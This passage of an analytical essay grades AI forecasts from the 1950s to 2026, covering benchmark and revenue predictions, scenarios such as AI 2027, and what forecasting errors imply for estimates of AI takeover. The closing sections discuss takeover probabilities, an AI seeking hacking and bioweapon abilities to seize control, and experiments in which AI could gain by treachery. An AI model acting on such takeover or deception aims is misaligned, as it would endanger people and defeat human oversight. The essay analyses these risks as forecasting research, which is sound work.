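Repeatedly predicting that AI is "about twenty years" away can still be reasonable, however. If AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait stays at twenty years no matter how long people have already waited. The median date in the original collection was 2030, only three years earlier than the median of the AI safety leaders polled in 2026. If those leaders are right, the collection's median will have been fairly accurate, even though the collection became a standard example of bad forecasting.

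### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser doubts that a sample like this supports strong conclusions. Forty-six of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The institute that paid for the search had close ties to the second and third, so its researchers may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, about twenty times as many.

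The famous failed forecasts are an even narrower selection. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and scientists who expected slow progress had little reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the time in a report that Muehlhauser, to his surprise, found largely correct. Few people cite either man as an example of AI forecasting.

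In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a survey about when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, and 32% said between 20 and 50. The largest group, 42%, correctly said it would take more than 50 years. This survey is the best evidence against the usual view that most of the field shared Simon and Minsky's optimism.

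Muehlhauser found that most researchers became cautious in the early 1970s and that the excitement of the 1980s was about expert systems for business, so experts have not been promising human-level AI continuously since the 1950s. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power.

To avoid this kind of selection, someone has to set the questions before the answers are known. Open Philanthropy did this in 2019, when it commissioned Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved by June 2023. But the questions ran for only about six months to six years, so they can't show how well anyone forecasts AI over decades.

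### Using the record today

Armstrong and Sotala's main advice still holds despite their mistake. They recommended much more uncertainty about any date for AI, which people often misread as a reason to expect AI later. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2050 and 2070, with every year equally likely. After reading about these failures, she widens her range to 2030–2090. Her median date is still 2060, but her chance of AGI by 2036 has risen from zero to about 10%.

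Sceptics can reply that betting against AI has worked for a long time, but that record doesn't show when it will stop working. Someone who had forecast every year since 1957 that AGI would not arrive within twenty years would have been right every time up to 2005, and we can't yet check her later forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2030, all her forecasts since 2010 will have been wrong, with no earlier mistake to warn her.

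The quality of forecasters' evidence has changed more than their confidence. Simon and Newell also cited the speed of progress, but they had only a few small programs and no way to measure that speed. Forecasters now have years of data on task lengths, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. These data should help, since Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that models generally did better than expert judgement. But they don't guarantee accuracy, because Cotra's biological-anchors model also used data and its date now looks about twenty years too late. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power contain real information about the future, but that too few of the field's forecasts have been resolved to show how far to trust its methods.

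Hinton was right that AI would get much better at reading images, but he wrongly assumed that this was most of a radiologist's job, and more data would not have corrected that mistake. Today's forecasters risk a similar error when they infer the chance of a takeover from the length of the software tasks AI can complete. Almost none of the forecasts that have come due since 1957 tested anyone's judgement about the steps between the two.

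## How AI forecasts made since 2021 have done

AI forecasts have become much easier to score since 2021, because several groups have set questions and deadlines before collecting answers. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much money it would earn. They have been less consistent about its effects on society, and they have almost no track record on catastrophe.

### Test scores and mathematics

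Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran some of the first of these contests between 2021 and 2023. Forecasters predicted AI's scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems, and they had thought the actual MATH score very unlikely. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the company Hypermind were the furthest off. The superforecasters' predictions were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranks the groups the other way round, with experts further off than forecasters, but in both accounts both groups predicted scores that were too low.

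Four questions about AI abilities from the 2022 existential-risk tournament have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
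| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more so. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios in the four rows would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed every one. Counted as a single surprise, the four outcomes favour the experts by only about three to one.

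The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

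Forecasts from a survey about 2025 did much better. The AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. The respondents followed AI closely. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
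|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, and the organisers later added this to the survey's reference figures, so some people started from 24% rather than 2%. Cotra answered about a week before the announcement. Her forecast was too low for FrontierMath and too high for nearly everything else, but she still came third out of 421.

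The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where they missed by 20 points. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would bring more scrutiny.

Forecasts for 2026 were much too low again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it but were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He also reported his own underestimates. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro,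 a set of programming problems, was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on the hard version in 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he guessed a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also thought in percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% on a test may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores doubled more than four times between November 2024 and the end of 2025. Someone who expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points each year would have missed nearly all of that increase.

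Forecasts of when AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics had the largest error. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

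Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, expected a solution much sooner. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and none did. His Brier score on that question was a bad 0.36, though he was wrong about the date by roughly a year. Someone who thought the solution was 28 years further off could have answered 0% and scored a perfect 0. A yes-or-no question with an early deadline rewards people who expect an event very late, even if it happens soon after the deadline.

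### Revenue

Even the AI Digest's respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of this error came from the survey's starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point. The old figure explains about two-fifths of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing by a factor of 4.8 in a year rather than 3.4.

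Superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 was too low. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may be too high.

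### Two scenarios

A scenario, unlike a set of separate questions, tests whether the forecaster understands how events fit together. Kokotajlo published one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He graded it in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He had predicted that excitement about chatbots would build through 2023, and that developers would then earn enough to cover training costs of over $100 million. For 2025 he expected developers to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering, in groups that checked one another's output. These groups, which he called "bureaucracies", closely resemble today's teams of AI agents. He foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also expected AI assistants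 to finally become useful in 2026, and thought that AI would not yet have raised economic growth.

His wrong predictions were mostly about politics and chip factories. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet until liberals and conservatives used separate technology, which did not happen. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research.

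Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions have a remarkable record, but it is hard to say how remarkable. He acknowledges that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years and that some of his predictions contained too few numbers to be graded. People also have more reason to reread a scenario that came true than the many that did not.

AI 2027 makes far more numerical predictions. In their review of those for 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's value rising from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and June 2025, but it took until October, so it rose at about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

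Their summary figure of 65% comes from averaging across categories, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The grade for time horizons depends on which of their own curves one uses. AI was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that AI 2027 placed between the start and end of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. If that pace continued, a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction would be only one or two years too early. By October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90% and considered AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts available.

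Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review checked the scenario's predictions for 2026 and found them largely right about revenue, power use, spending on data centres, coding and hacking. Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the scenario into 66 testable claims, had estimated that events were moving at about 70% of its pace until METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. But contrary to the scenario, the stock market had not risen 30% in 2026, and no crowd of 10,000 had protested against AI in Washington. Campaigners had focused instead on opposing data centres, with some success in the midterm elections.

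The part of the scenario that people can check so far describes companies improving and selling AI under human control. Someone could have got all of it right and still be wrong about what a superintelligence would do, so checking it doesn't test the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone.

### Famous claims and their deadlines

People who make bold predictions in public have more often been too early. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded a collection of forecasts about that year and found that most had expected too much. She attributes this partly to selection, since people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks only one of five settled claims as correct, the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Sam Altman's prediction that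 AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Both Taylor and the Ledger count this as a miss, though Taylor calls it "mostly false" because AI was already better than people at some things. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026. He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, but it still does worse than ordinary employees at much of the office work that Epoch AI tested, so this forecast will almost certainly be wrong too.

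Dario Amodei's best-known prediction is harder to grade. He said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, but he did not specify whose code, or whether to count lines or the amount of human work replaced. Taylor graded it false "in the relevant sense" because she does not think the number of lines matters. It was also false by number of lines if he meant code in general. It came true later at his own company, Anthropic, which reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, 18 months after he spoke.

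That delay fits Todd's rule that whatever company leaders expect within six months will probably take six to 18 months. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human doesn't fit the rule, because it has already gone unfulfilled for longer than that.

Sceptics who said progress was stopping have done no better. Nearly all the progress described here came after Gary Marcus claimed in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, including the rise in FrontierMath scores from 2% to 94% in the 22 months after November 2024. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In 2023 Taylor expected that AI would still fail in 2025 at some word puzzles that people find easy, and she now says she underestimated it.

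Marcus did better with a specific forecast. He correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would be able to do more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Saying that AI cannot yet do a particular list of things is much safer than saying that it has stopped improving, but people often treat the first claim as evidence for the second.

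### How sure the forecasters were

Some forecasters give ranges instead of single numbers. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten of their 90% ranges should contain the right answer. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, asked people to give such ranges for questions about AI, and the ranges were far too narrow. Todd's results are similar, though he made only five formal forecasts. Three fell within his ranges, and progress was faster than he expected on the other two. People who expect rapid progress and people who expect little can both make this mistake, and they can correct it by widening their ranges in each direction.

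The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes it every autumn with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 (48%) were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Of the 47 made since 2021, 21 were right, 10 partly right and 16 wrong. The forecasts carry no probabilities, so these results don't measure calibration. A 48% success rate would be excellent for events Benaich thought unlikely and poor for ones he was sure of.

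His results by subject are more useful. With half credit for partly correct forecasts, those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75%, those about research 63%, and those about geopolitics and investment 38% each. In many of his misses, he got the direction right but expected the change too soon. In 2023, for example, he predicted that within a year somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but nobody did until later.

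Benaich's latest list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. The forecast would be very bold under LEAP's definition, while some people using looser definitions would say that AGI has already arrived.

### Jobs and daily life

Forecasts about how people would use AI have been roughly right or a little low. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Kokotajlo predicted in a 2021 essay that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots in 2026, and more than a billion now do.

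Forecasts of AI's effects on society have more often been too high, especially the dramatic ones. An online commentator predicted in 2025 that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The AI Digest's respondents thought that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment yet. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the people who were right about the models had been wrong about their social and economic effects. The lack of large effects so far gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect them to take decades, but many people with short timelines also predicted a few years without them.

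Part of the problem is that AI's usefulness is harder to measure than its benchmark performance. People often can't tell how much AI is helping even with their own work. In an early METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Revenue is easier to measure, and it suggests that customers find AI more useful than the slow changes in output and employment imply.

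### What the errors imply about takeover

Almost no forecasts of AI catastrophe can be scored yet. Miles Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI capabilities that "could cause a very serious incident", with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor marked this as probably false, but the forecast was about what AI could do, so the absence of a disaster does not refute it. Brundage gets some support from OpenAI's decision in 2025 to raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high". Respondents to the AI Digest's survey had given this only a 30% chance. A model can be rated "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training.

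The lack of an AI takeover so far doesn't count against the people who worry about one either. Cotra, who is one of them, gave only a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be able to do nearly all AI research without human staff.

The benchmark results are a good reason to expect AGI sooner for anyone who took a late date from superforecasters or broad surveys of researchers, since those groups have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The results are a weaker reason for people who already expected scores to rise quickly. In the AI Digest's survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that a person can correctly forecast high scores and still think they are weak evidence of when AI will be able to do whole jobs.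 Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagrees with Lifland mainly on that point.

Faster progress can raise the probability of takeover only so far unless the forecaster also changes her mind about what happens once AGI exists. With Carlsmith's 2021 figures, moving from the late dates for AGI to the early ones raised the chance of takeover by the end of 2036 from 0.6% to 6%. That tenfold increase would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on safety. But no date for AGI could raise the chance above 8.3%, which is the chance those figures give of AGI ever leading to takeover.

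She might also have reasons to raise the 8.3%. Hacking and help with biological weapons were among the abilities that the AI Digest's respondents underestimated most, and an AI trying to take over would probably want both. But this evidence comes from only two questions in one survey, and an AI that can hack into a power grid won't necessarily want to. The closest thing to a scored forecast about what AI would want is in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He predicted that by 2025 researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that the results would be confusing and disputed. Researchers did set up such situations by then, and people still disagree about what the results mean.
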